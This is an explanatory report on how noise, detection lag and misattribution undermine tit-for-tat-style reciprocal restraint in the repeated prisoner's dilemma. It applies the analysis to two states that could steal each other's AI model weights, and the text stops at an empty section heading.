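# Noise, late detection and wrong blame as threats to reciprocal restraint

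## Reciprocal restraint and the ways it can be misread

In reciprocal restraint, two rivals each avoid harming the other because each expects retaliation in kind. This doesn't require a treaty, a court or goodwill. In parts of the First World War trenches, soldiers defied their commanders' orders and avoided shooting to kill as long as the men opposite did the same. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used this case, mathematics and two computer tournaments to argue that self-interested parties can maintain such restraint without an authority to enforce it.

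Reciprocal restraint depends on each party retaliating when it is harmed, so each has to know when it has been harmed and who did it. Soldiers know when someone is shooting at them, but a government may not discover for months that a rival has copied one of its computer files, and may then suspect the wrong country.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually study reciprocal restraint through the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two parties, A and B, choose at the same time whether to hold back or violate ("cooperate" and "defect" in the technical literature). The table gives A's points for each outcome, using Axelrod's standard values. B's points mirror them.

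| | B holds back | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| A violates | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by violating and 3 by holding back. If B violates, A gets 1 by violating and nothing by holding back. A therefore does better by violating whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both violate and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This happens with any payoffs where T > R > P > S. The usual definition also requires that 2R exceed T + S, so that the two cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Here, taking turns would give each an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady restraint.

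A simpler version of the game uses only two numbers. A violation lowers the victim's payoff by b and raises the violator's by c, with b larger than c. If mutual restraint counts as zero, then T = c, R = 0, P = c − b and S = −b. With b = 3 and c = 1, for example, the four payoffs are 1, 0, −2 and −3, which are in the required order. Because a violator always gains c, this version cannot represent games in which the gain from violating depends on what the rival does. Under the standard values, for example, the gain is 2 points against a rival who holds back and 1 point against a rival who violates.

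Repetition changes the problem only if nobody knows which round will be the last. In a known last round, both sides violate because there is no future to protect. Violating in the round before it then can't make the last round any worse, so both violate there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With no known end, a violation today can reduce later gains, and how much that loss matters today depends on the discount factor, δ (Axelrod writes w). The discount factor is the value of the next round relative to the present one, a number between 0 and 1. It is below 1 because people care less about later gains and because the relationship may end before the gains arrive. At δ = 0.9, one point in every round forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which sums to 1/(1 − δ), or 10 points.

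Tit-for-tat is the simplest rule for making a violation today lead to losses later. A party using it starts with restraint, then copies the last move it saw the other side make. A rival who violates in every round against such a party collects 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round. At δ = 0.9 that comes to 14 points, compared with 30 for steady restraint. At δ = 0.5 both come to 6 points, so the prospect of endless retaliation no longer gives the rival a reason to prefer restraint.

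Tit-for-tat became famous through Axelrod's tournaments. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for playing the repeated game, and fourteen entered. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, in games of 200 rounds. Tit-for-tat, sent in by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, was the simplest entry and won. It averaged 504 points a game, where unbroken mutual restraint earns 600 and unbroken mutual violation earns 200. None of the top eight entries violated first, except perhaps in the closing moves.

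A second tournament had 63 entries, made up of 62 submissions and the random program, according to Tesfatsion (2003) in *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments*. Entrants knew the earlier results but, unlike in the first tournament, did not know how long the games would last. Tit-for-tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code to run on modern machines and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in 63% of the replays, so its second victory was likely but not assured.

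In both tournaments, the programs received information about every move without error. In the surviving code, each program receives the opponent's previous move as a 0 or a 1, and that digit is always right. Axelrod acknowledged that the basic model leaves out, among other things, trouble in carrying out a choice and uncertainty about what the other player had just done.

### Two states that could steal each other's AI models

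Both omissions matter a great deal when the violation is a theft of model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Training is expensive, and whoever copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The victim keeps its own copy, which still works as before, so nothing is visibly missing.

Let A and B be two states whose companies each hold valuable models. A state holds back when it neither steals the other's weights nor has anyone steal them on its behalf, and it violates when it does either. In the simplest version of the game, a state retaliates by stealing in turn, though any response that harms the other side enough would also work. A round is a period, say three months, in which each government chooses whether to hold back or violate.

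Theft is a realistic option for a capable state. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), citing a Financial Times report, places the two American developers at or just below level 3 of 5 on the research institute RAND's scale of how well a company protects its model weights. Level 3 keeps out criminals but does not reliably keep out skilled hackers working for a government. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes one way labs have reacted, which is to recruit former intelligence staff. The immediate victim is therefore a company, whose security team may be the first to notice anything, but a government decides whether to retaliate.

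Here, the gain c is the time and money the thief saves by not developing the model, minus the cost and risk of the operation. The loss b is mostly a loss of exclusivity, because the victim paid for a lead that it no longer has. It also includes the danger that the stolen copy spreads further or that someone misuses it, which the thief may care about less.

Nothing guarantees that b is larger than c. If c were larger, both states would do better under unrestricted theft than under mutual restraint, so the arrangement would not be worth protecting. The assumption is most doubtful when the states are unequal. Axelrod allows the players' payoffs to differ, provided that each player ranks the four outcomes in the required order. A state far behind in AI may not rank them that way, since it could gain years from a single theft and has little worth stealing in return. Such a state would prefer mutual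 theft to mutual restraint, and a threat to steal from it would not deter it. The simple game fits two states that each have something to lose, or a leading state that can retaliate by other means.

The parties also need to agree on what counts as a violation, and they may not. Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another, transfers ability without copying any weights. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is weaker than an order, so one government could regard such a campaign as a violation by the rival state while the other regards it as the business of private firms. Better detection would not settle that disagreement, because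 the two sides could accept every fact about the campaign and still classify it differently.

### Errors between the act and the answer

Even when parties agree on what restraint means, noise can disrupt it. Noise is any error that separates what a party meant to do, what it did and what the other side saw. Knight and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a small chance that a player's intended move flips to its opposite.

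Such a flip is an *execution error*. In the theft case, it is a violation that the violator's own government did not intend. Suppose A's leaders have ordered restraint, but a contractor working for A's intelligence service copies B's weights anyway. B correctly sees that a theft took place, and is wrong only if it concludes that A's leaders, who may not know about the theft, decided on it. The theory allows for this, since Axelrod did not assume that a nation acts with a single mind and accepted that its moves may result from bureaucratic politics.

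In a perception error, one government acts as it intended and the other misreads the act. A *false alarm* occurs when B sees a violation although A held back. For example, an engineer at B's leading laboratory moves the weights to a new data centre overnight without telling the security team, and the team concludes that A's hackers have taken them. The false-alarm rate, α, is the share of A's peaceful rounds in which B makes this mistake. A *missed detection* occurs when A commits a violation and B fails to see it, as when A's hackers copy the weights and B's security team notices nothing. The missed-detection rate, β, is the share of A's violations that B misses. Lowering one rate tends to raise the other, because a security team that demands more evidence before raising the alarm will raise fewer false alarms but miss more thefts.

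How far B should trust an alarm depends on how often A violates, as well as on the two error rates. Suppose that A violates in 1% of rounds, and that B misreads 2% of peaceful rounds as violations (α) and misses 50% of actual violations (β). In 10,000 rounds there are 100 violations, of which B sees 50, and 9,900 peaceful rounds, of which B misreads 198. So about four in five alarms are false. If A violated less often, the proportion would be even higher. Answering every alarm could therefore harm a working arrangement, because most of B's responses would follow rounds in which A had done nothing wrong.

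*Misattribution* requires a third state, C, which steals B's weights using tools that B's investigators associate with A, so B blames A. As in a false alarm, A held back but faces punishment anyway. Here, however, B has suffered a real loss and has real evidence of an intrusion, so it will find A's denial unconvincing. C goes unpunished. The two-player game cannot represent this error, because a player who knows that a violation took place also knows who committed it.

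B may also see A's actions accurately, but late. *Detection lag*, L, is the number of extra rounds before a party can first respond to a violation. In the ordinary game a party responds in the next round, so L is zero. Suppose each round is a quarter, and A steals in the first quarter of one year but B can't respond until the first quarter of the next. The response then comes in round five instead of round two, so L is 3. A can keep stealing during those three extra rounds while B, suspecting nothing, continues to hold back.

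### Public and private monitoring

The damage an error does depends partly on who knows about it. Under public monitoring, both sides see the same signal of what happened, while under private monitoring each side sees its own signal and cannot know what the other has seen. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, illustrate the difference with price-fixing. Firms that have agreed to limit their output cannot observe one another's factories, but if they all sell the same product, they can all observe its market price. When the price drops, every firm knows that every other firm has seen it drop. Secret price-cutting is harder to police because each firm sees only its own sales, and a bad month might mean either that a competitor has cheated or that demand has fallen.

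A public signal can still be wrong. If weak demand lowers the price, firms may punish one another even though nobody cheated. But they all know that a punishment has begun and what triggered it. With private signals, they lack this common knowledge. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) traces the mathematical difficulty of such games to that lack.

Bhaskar and van Damme use a small example to show how serious the difficulty is. Two traders exchange fruit over two seasons, one sending lychees and the other mangoes. Good fruit occasionally spoils on the way, and neither trader sees the condition in which their own shipment arrives. Each would like to send cheap fruit, and only the threat that a partner who receives bad fruit will refuse to trade in the second season deters them. Suppose both traders are certain to send good fruit in the first season. A trader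 who opens a crate of rotten mangoes must then conclude that they spoiled in transit. The partner has almost certainly received good lychees and expects to go on trading, so refusing to trade would sacrifice a good exchange for no benefit, and the trader lets the matter pass. But if both traders would let it pass, the threat disappears, and neither has a reason to send good fruit in the first place.

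In this example, letting the disappointed trader complain does not help, even though a complaint would make the private signal public. The complaint would have to lead to a punishment that also hurts the trader, who therefore keeps quiet. This is a severe case, with a fixed end and perfectly calculating traders, and Bhaskar and van Damme cite other work in which messages restore cooperation when the game has no fixed end.

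Monitoring of weight theft is close to fully private, because A normally cannot see B's security logs. Suppose that A has held back throughout, but B suffers a false alarm and responds by stealing weights from one of A's companies. If A discovers the theft, there are three possible explanations. B may have abandoned the arrangement, or it may be responding to something that one of A's own agencies did without permission, or to something that never happened. If monitoring were public, A would have seen the original alarm and could recognise the theft as a reply to it. Instead, A sees only an intrusion by B after a long period in which A, as far as its leaders know, did nothing wrong. If A is playing tit-for-tat, it now steals from B, and B takes that theft as confirmation that its original alarm was correct.

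## How one error sets off alternating retaliation

If two states both play tit-for-tat, one mistake is enough to start a feud. Suppose A's rogue contractor copies B's weights in the second quarter, and nobody makes a mistake after that.

### The echo, round by round

| Round | A | B | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | violates by mistake | holds back | 5 | 0 |
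| 3 | holds back | violates, answering round 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | violates, answering round 3 | holds back | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | holds back | violates, answering round 4 | 0 | 5 |

In round 3, B steals because it saw A steal in round 2, while A holds back because it saw B hold back. In round 4 they swap roles, and they keep swapping for as long as the relationship lasts. Axelrod called this pattern an echo. Each state averages 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for unbroken restraint. In the simpler version of the game, with b = 3 and c = 1, each averages −1 instead of zero, which is half the loss from mutual violation.

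If B had only imagined the theft in round 2, it would still have stolen in round 3, and every later move would match the table. El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013) show in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* that errors in carrying out a move and errors in reading the rival's move change tit-for-tat's behaviour in exactly the same way. For many other rules, the two kinds of error have different effects.

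A second error can end the feud or make it worse. In round 6, A is due to steal and B to hold back. If A's operation fails, or B overlooks it, B has no reason to retaliate in round 7 and both states return to restraint. But if B also steals in round 6 by mistake, each state has a theft to retaliate for, and both steal in every round from then on.

In one game of Axelrod's first tournament, tit-for-tat faced JOSS, an entry that played the same way except that one time in ten it violated after seeing restraint. These violations were meant to gain a few points, but tit-for-tat responds to them as it would to accidents. After JOSS violated on move 6, the two programs took turns retaliating. On move 25 JOSS violated again when it was otherwise due to hold back, and from then on both programs violated on every move. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, when each could have had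 600.

Unlike players following tit-for-tat, people can explain themselves after an error. In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau retell a British officer's story from the First World War. British and German soldiers were standing in the open on their parapets when a salvo of shells arrived, hurting no one. As the British took cover and swore, a German climbed back up and shouted an apology, blaming the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology convinced the British because it fitted the German infantry's earlier behaviour. Tit-for-tat uses neither kind of evidence, because it responds only to the last move. A government could also apologise for a rogue contractor, but it would have to admit to a theft that the other side might never have noticed.

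Governments do not always answer errors in kind. Ioannou (2014), in *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, gives Cold War examples of an execution error and a perception error. The first is the crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber in Greenland in 1968. The second is the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner in 1983, which killed all 269 people aboard. Soviet officials defended the shooting by saying that the aircraft was on a spy mission. Ioannou describes a short rise in tension after the crash and a much sharper one after the shooting, but no series of matching reprisals. Alternating retaliation is therefore a prediction about states that follow tit-for-tat strictly, and real governments may follow it loosely or not at all.

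### Why restraint falls to half

Two tit-for-tat players, A and B, generate two independent chains of replies. One starts with A's move in round 1, continues with B's in round 2, then A's in round 3, and so on. The other starts with B's move in round 1 and continues with A's in round 2. In an echo, one chain consists of violations while the other remains peaceful, whereas in mutual violation both consist of violations.

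Now suppose that every move has the same small chance of flipping to its opposite. A flip turns a peaceful chain into a chain of violations, and with equal probability it turns a chain of violations back into a peaceful one. After enough rounds, a chain is therefore equally likely to be in either condition, whatever its condition at the start. Each state holds back in half of all rounds. If errors in the two chains are independent, the four possible outcomes (both hold back, only A violates, only B violates, both violate) each occur in a quarter of rounds. A's average payoff is then

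(3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

This result does not depend on the error rate, as long as it is above zero; a rate of zero has no effect. Rarer errors start fewer feuds, but each feud lasts longer because it takes another error to end it, and the two effects cancel exactly. An error rate of one in a million therefore has the same long-run effect as one in ten.

The drop from 3 to 2.25 understates the loss, because Axelrod's scoring generously rewards a state that violates alone. In the simpler version of the game, where only b and c matter, the average falls exactly halfway from mutual restraint to mutual violation, so half of the benefit of the arrangement is lost.

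Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, established that tit-for-tat does drastically worse with noise, however low the noise is. Glynatsi (2017), in *Another side of Tit For Tat*, tested one form of this claim, that two tit-for-tat players under noise do no better than a player who chooses at random. Glynatsi simulated 500-round matches at many noise levels, pairing tit-for-tat either with itself or with a program that held back at random half the time, and found that the average scores from the two pairings agreed.

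*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) also reports a sudden break of this kind, in populations where successful rules spread. It uses an indicator of whether repetition favours cooperation. For fixed rules that respond only to the rival's last move, such as tit-for-tat, the indicator is 5 without errors, which is strongly favourable. With any error at all, it goes to infinity and repetition no longer helps. Fixed rules that also respond to the player's own last move keep some advantage while errors are rare, so the collapse seems to be a weakness of rules as simple as tit-for-tat rather than of retaliation itself.

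### Unequal rates of false alarm and missed detection

The 50% result requires errors in both directions to be equally common. There is no reason to expect this in the theft of model weights, where a security team might miss most thefts but rarely see one that didn't happen. The calculation below is original to this report. It assumes that both states play tit-for-tat, that they have the same error rates as each other, and that errors are independent from round to round.

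Take one of the two chains of replies, and let r be the share of its moves that are peaceful in the long run. A peaceful move draws a violation in reply only if there is a false alarm, which has probability α. A violation draws a peaceful reply only if the victim misses it, which has probability β. In each round, then, the chance that the chain turns from restraint to violation is rα, and the chance that it turns back is (1 − r)β. In the long run these must be equal, because otherwise r would still be rising or falling. Solving rα = (1 − r)β gives

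r = β / (α + β).

| False alarms (α) | Missed detections (β) | Long-run share of restraint | Average points a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1% | 60% | 98% | 2.98 |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The three cases differ so much because β determines how long a feud lasts. Each violation has a chance β of going unanswered, so a false alarm leads on average to 1/β violations before the chain becomes peaceful again. That average is 100 when β is 1% and less than two when β is 60%.

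At β = 0, a feud never ends. The first false alarm starts alternating retaliation, and another eventually turns the peaceful chain into violations too. With α at 1%, both steps together take about 150 rounds on average, after which the two states violate in every round. The game between JOSS and tit-for-tat followed the same pattern because JOSS's random moves only ever turned restraint into violation.

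Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found the same contrast in simulations of many rules. Noise in the hostile direction drove easily provoked rules into alternating retaliation or permanent violation. Noise in the friendly direction allowed forgiving rules to escape such feuds, but also exposed them to exploitation.

The 98% figure rests on the assumption that neither state ever steals except by mistake or in retaliation. Under that assumption, poor detection appears to benefit a state, since a theft that nobody notices provokes no reply. But if B misses 60% of thefts, A's leaders can also steal deliberately and expect no response three times out of five, which weakens their reason to hold back. The figure describes how two committed tit-for-tat players would behave and is no evidence that either would remain committed. B would ideally overlook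 accidental thefts and catch deliberate ones, but the two look alike in its security logs.

### How many rounds the damage takes

A long-run average can mislead when it takes a very long time to reach. If each side makes an error in 1% of rounds, about 98% of rounds pass without error, and the first error takes about 50 rounds to occur on average. If each round lasts three months, that is more than twelve years. Two states that deal with each other for only 20 rounds, or five years, have a 67% chance of making no error.

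The average payoff therefore falls slowly. Two tit-for-tat players who start in restraint and make errors in 1% of their moves average 2.90 points a round over 20 rounds, 2.46 over 200 and 2.29 over 1,000. Over 500 rounds, the match length Glynatsi used, the expected average is 2.34, so at low noise their score can only approximately match a random player's. At an error rate of 10%, the first error comes after about five rounds, and the average is soon close to 2.25.

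The discount factor determines how much the later rounds matter. At δ = 0.9, a 1% error rate reduces the weighted average only slightly, from 3 points to 2.90. At δ = 0.99, it reduces the average to 2.53. Patience strengthens the threat of later retaliation, but a patient government also gives more weight to the distant rounds in which feuds are common, so noise lowers its average more.

Two states that expect to be rivals for a few years and rarely misread each other could reasonably use tit-for-tat and hope to avoid an echo. The case for it is much weaker if the rivalry has no expected end or if investigators often make mistakes. States whose error comes early can also expect to fare worse than the average. An echo that starts in the second quarter, as in the table of moves above, should last about another 50 rounds if further errors are equally rare, and it is as likely to end in mutual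 violation as in restraint.

### Harsher punishment after an error

Some rules aim to prevent feuds by threatening more than a single reprisal. The harshest is *grim trigger*, under which a party holds back until it sees one violation and then violates forever. Without errors, two parties using it would never have to carry out the threat, but a single error ends restraint permanently. If A violates by mistake in round 2, B violates from round 3 onwards, and A sees this and violates from round 4 onwards. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) notes the same result in a version of the game where the players move in turn. If each side has a 1% chance of error per round, two grim players have about a 13% chance of still holding back after 100 rounds.

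A milder rule does almost as badly. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), a set of lecture notes, describes "two tits for tat", which answers every violation with two. Suppose again that A violates by mistake in round 2. B punishes in rounds 3 and 4. A treats B's round 3 punishment as a new violation and starts its own two rounds of punishment in round 4. Both states violate in round 4, so each has a new violation to answer, and both violate in every later round.

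Under tit-for-tat it takes two errors to reach mutual violation, while under two tits for tat it takes one. Mutual violation is also harder to leave under two tits for tat. If A mistakenly holds back for a round, B is still punishing A for the round before, so the mutual violation continues. When one error is enough to start mutual violation but ending it takes several close together, making errors rarer does not help in the long run, because it reduces the chance of recovery more than the chance of collapse.

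A state might still choose a harsh rule because it deters deliberate theft more strongly, which is an advantage when violations are easy to see and hard to commit by accident. Under noise, though, the same rule leads the state to punish a rival harshly when it did nothing wrong, and the rival then retaliates harshly against the state that misread it.

### Results in which mistakes help

Some published results suggest that errors can also do good, unlike the errors discussed so far. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, considered which rules are *evolutionarily stable*. A rule is stable if, once nearly everyone in a population uses it, no small group using a different rule can do well enough to spread. Earlier work had shown that no fixed rule is stable in the repeated game without errors.

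If everyone plays tit-for-tat and nobody makes mistakes, no violation ever occurs. A player who always holds back then scores the same as a tit-for-tat player, and such players can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, a player who always violates can exploit them. Occasional mistakes remove the tie because the two kinds of player respond differently to the violations that result.

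Boyd showed that when mistakes are always possible, a rule can be stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Plain tit-for-tat fails this requirement because of the echo. Suppose both players use tit-for-tat and B has just violated by mistake. If A retaliates as the rule requires, it earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth about 26 points at δ = 0.9. If A lets the violation pass, it earns 3 in every round, which is worth 30. With the standard payoffs, a player patient enough to have a δ above two thirds does better by letting the violation pass than by following tit-for-tat.

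The reciprocal rule that meets Boyd's requirement is a modified version of tit-for-tat, not the original. Boyd also showed that violating in every round meets the requirement. Mistakes can thus protect either a population that already practises the right form of reciprocity or a population of constant violators, and the result gives no reason to expect the first rather than the second. A later paper, *Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, also finds that mistakes make some conditionally cooperative rules stable, but only if the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

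Bendor (1993), in *Uncertainty and the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that imperfect monitoring does not always harm cooperation, contrary to general belief. Monitoring errors do force a sharp trade-off between being cooperative and being hard to exploit. But random shocks can raise the tournament scores of certain rules that never violate first, and imperfect monitoring can help cooperation emerge in a population where no rule starts out friendly.

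The arithmetic of the two chains suggests one way this could happen, though it is an illustration and not Bendor's own argument. Two states that copy each other's last move but begin by violating would, with perfect information, violate forever and earn 1 point a round. If each sometimes misses a violation, one of them will eventually hold back for a round, and the other will copy that restraint. The formula β/(α + β) does not depend on how the two states began. With equal error rates, a hostile pair therefore rises from no restraint to 50%, and from 1 point to 2.25, while a friendly pair falls to the same level. For two states that already steal each other's models every quarter, an overlooked theft could start a truce, provided that both copy what they see, since a state that steals regardless of what its rival does would keep the weights and not return the restraint.

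## Forgiving some violations: generous tit-for-tat and its limit

An echo between two tit-for-tat players lasts because each retaliation gives the other side a new violation to answer. Leaving some violations unanswered can end the echo. Under *generous tit-for-tat*, a state holds back whenever it saw its rival hold back. After seeing a violation, it still holds back with a fixed probability, g. Ordinary tit-for-tat is the case where g = 0, and a state with g = 1 never retaliates.

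### How random forgiveness ends an echo

Suppose that A and B each forgive a violation with probability 1/3, and that A's rogue contractor copies B's weights. B retaliates with probability 2/3. If it does, A retaliates in turn with probability 2/3, and so on. The chance that the feud lasts at least five replies is (2/3)^5, or about 13%, and the chance that it lasts at least ten is less than 2%. On average, the contractor's theft leads to two further thefts. Under strict tit-for-tat, the retaliation would continue until another error happened to end it.

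The formula for long-run restraint between two tit-for-tat players, r = β/(α + β), needs only small changes. A violation now draws a peaceful reply if the victim misses it, or sees it and forgives it, which has probability β + (1 − β)g. A peaceful move draws a violation only if there is a false alarm that the other side does not forgive, which has probability α(1 − g). So

r = [β + (1 − β)g] / [β + (1 − β)g + α(1 − g)].

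With both error rates at 1%, the results are as follows.

| Generosity (g) | Long-run share of restraint | Average points a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 5% | 86% | 2.84 |
| 10% | 92% | 2.92 |
| 33% | 98% | 2.98 |

Even a little forgiveness repairs most of the damage. Without it, a violation has a 1% chance of going unanswered. Forgiving one violation in twenty raises that chance to about 6%, so feuds end six times as fast. If the errors are slips in execution, forgiving one violation in three yields 97% restraint, compared with 98% if they are misreadings, because a slip is itself a violation and forgiveness comes too late to prevent it.

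Generosity helps most when no violations are missed. In that case, with a 1% false-alarm rate, strict tit-for-tat ends in permanent violation, while forgiving one violation in three keeps restraint at 98%.

### The ceiling on generosity

A rival that expects forgiveness may start to violate on purpose. Molander found that some unconditional generosity can repair the damage from noise without exposing players to exploitation, but only up to a limit. To find that limit, we can ignore errors and discounting and suppose that B uses generous tit-for-tat. Because B looks only at A's last move, A has to consider only two patterns of exploitation, violating every round or every other round. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) describes the earlier results behind this simplification.

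If A violates in every round, it gets T when B forgives, which happens with probability g, and P when B retaliates, for an average of P + g(T − P). This is no better than the R it would get from steady restraint as long as g is at most (R − P)/(T − P). With the standard payoffs, A averages 1 + 4g, which is no more than 3 as long as g is at most 1/2.

If A alternates between violating and holding back, it gets T in the round when it violates. In the next round it gets R if B forgives or S if B retaliates. A's expected payoff over the two rounds is T + gR + (1 − g)S, compared with 2R for restraint, so alternating gains A nothing as long as g is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S). With the standard payoffs, A expects 5 + 3g from alternating and 6 from restraint, so the limit on g is 1/3.

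The ceiling is the smaller of these two values, which is 1/3 for the standard payoffs. At g = 40%, for example, a constant violator averages only 2.6 points, but an alternating one averages 3.1. In the simpler version of the game, both limits equal 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1.

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) credits the formula to Molander, who compared the payoffs of pairs of rules. Nowak and Sigmund arrived at the same level of forgiveness in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992) by simulating a population in which successful rules spread. They drew 99 rules at random, each with its own probabilities of holding back after restraint and after a violation. They then added a version of tit-for-tat that made the wrong choice 1% of the time. All 100 rules began with equal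 shares of the population and played for the standard payoffs.

At first the rule closest to constant violation seemed about to eliminate all the others. Then the rule closest to tit-for-tat spread and looked like the winner. Much later it declined too, and the rule closest to always holding back after restraint, and holding back one time in three after a violation, finally took over.

It makes sense that tit-for-tat spreads first, since it loses almost nothing to a constant violator. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, note that generous tit-for-tat fares very poorly in a population of violators and needs some other rule to spread first. Once violators are rare, generous players do better because they have fewer feuds.

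Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that the same outcome is possible in a simplified population with only three rules: constant violation, near-tit-for-tat and a generous rule. If the generous players forgive somewhat more than the ceiling allows, they no longer take over. With payoffs like the standard ones, the constant violators can still die out, but the generous players then share the population with near-tit-for-tat players, whose occasional violations often go unpunished.

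### The restraint condition with errors

The ceiling assumes that B sees everything A does and that A cares as much about the next round as about this one. Both assumptions are easy to relax in the simpler version of the game.

Suppose A is deciding whether to violate in the current round. It would gain c at once. If it holds back, B will violate in the next round with probability α(1 − g), after a false alarm that B does not forgive. If A violates, B will retaliate with probability (1 − β)(1 − g), having seen the violation and not forgiven it. By violating, A therefore raises the chance of a violation by B by the difference between the two, which is (1 − g)(1 − α − β). Each violation by B costs A b, and because it comes one round later, A values that loss at δb today. A has no reason to violate as long as

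δ(1 − g)(1 − α − β) ≥ c/b.

This is the *restraint condition*. A faces the same calculation in every round, because B reacts only to A's last move and A's gain from violating is the same whatever B does. If the left side is larger, A's best policy is to hold back in every round, and if it is smaller, to violate in every round. Without errors, the condition becomes g ≤ 1 − c/(δb), the level of forgiveness that Schmid and colleagues (2021) derive in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*. They also show that restraint is impossible when δ is below c/b, since g would then have to be negative. If B can respond only after a lag, A discounts the retaliation more heavily and the condition is harder to meet.

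*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a paper from October 2026, calls 1 − g the degree of reciprocity, which measures how strongly a player's behaviour depends on the other's last move. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who always holds back or always violates. Errors reduce it further, to (1 − g)(1 − α − β), because A's choice can influence B only as far as B can tell the two choices apart. At α + β = 1, B's alarms carry no information about what A did, and no rule based on them can deter A.

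In the condition, b is what A loses when B retaliates, and c is what A gains from stealing. When the two states are unequal, both values must be A's own. If A has little worth stealing, its b is low, so B can forgive it less often than it could forgive an equal.

### Missed detections use up the room for forgiveness

With b three times c and δ close to 1, the condition allows at most about two thirds of A's violations to go unpunished. This limit includes both the violations B misses and those it forgives, so if B misses 60% of thefts, it can forgive few of those it detects. The table assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%.

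| Missed detections (β) | Highest g that still deters | Restraint at g = 0 | Restraint at the highest g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 52% | 96.8% | 99.3% |
| 60% | 15% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| 70% | none | – | – |

The last two columns assume that neither state steals deliberately. That assumption fails at β = 70%, where A is better off stealing every quarter even if B plays strict tit-for-tat. Strict tit-for-tat deters deliberate theft only up to a missed-detection rate of about 66%. If A is less patient, B can forgive even less. At β = 60% and δ = 0.9, B can forgive only 5% of the thefts it sees.

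A government that misses most thefts has a strong reason not to be generous, and it also has less need to be. When β is 60%, feuds are already short, and forgiving 15% of the thefts the government notices raises long-run restraint by only 0.3 percentage points.

B chooses g but can only guess β, because it has no record of the thefts it misses. Suppose B believes that it misses 30% of thefts and decides to forgive half of those it sees. If it is right, A is still deterred. If it actually misses 60%, the left side of the condition falls to about 0.2, below the required 0.33, and A gains by stealing in every round. B would then see more thefts than before, but because it sees only two in five, it could underestimate the increase for some time.

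Boyd and Mathew (2021), in *Arbitration supports reciprocity when there are frequent perception errors*, find a similar limit on forgiveness in a model with a different kind of error, in which a player sometimes violates while believing that it held back. For the values they use, the highest safe level of forgiveness falls from about 0.6 when errors are rare to below 0.4 when they are common. They conclude that generous tit-for-tat can restore cooperation only if such errors are infrequent. They also argue that misperceptions are common in real relationships, but acknowledge that nobody has measured how common.

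### Waiting for a second violation

A state could also be lenient in a predictable way by playing *tit-for-two-tats*, which *Evolutionary games on graphs* defines as violating only after the other side has violated twice in a row. A single mistake then doesn't start a cycle of retaliation.

This rule does better than generous tit-for-tat when accidents are the only problem. If false alarms occur independently in 1% of peaceful rounds, B sees two in a row only about once in 10,000 rounds. Even then, B violates once, and A lets a single violation pass. The two states hold back in about 99.99% of rounds, compared with 98% when both use generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3. In practice, false alarms may not be independent, because a badly configured monitoring system that raises one in one quarter might well raise another in the next.

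Deliberate violations are a much bigger problem. A rival that steals in one quarter, holds back in the next and then steals again never commits two violations in a row, so it never provokes retaliation. With the standard payoffs it averages 4 points a round instead of 3, while its victim averages 1.5. Making the rival more patient doesn't help, because it faces no later punishment. Under generous tit-for-tat with g = 1/3, the same alternating pattern earns exactly 3 points a round, so the rival gains nothing by it. Random forgiveness is harder to exploit because the rival cannot know which violation will go unpunished.

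B could count violations over a longer period instead of requiring two in a row. But if A knows that B tolerates, say, one theft a year, A can steal once a year.

Tit-for-two-tats also works poorly against thefts that are hard to see. If B misses 60% of thefts, the chance that it sees both of two consecutive thefts is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. With b = 3 and c = 1, a rival that steals in every round gains 1 per round and loses an average of 0.48 to retaliation. Under strict tit-for-tat, it would lose an average of 1.2. Once B misses more than about 42% of thefts, tit-for-two-tats fails to deter even constant theft.

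### Do generous rules win noisy tournaments?

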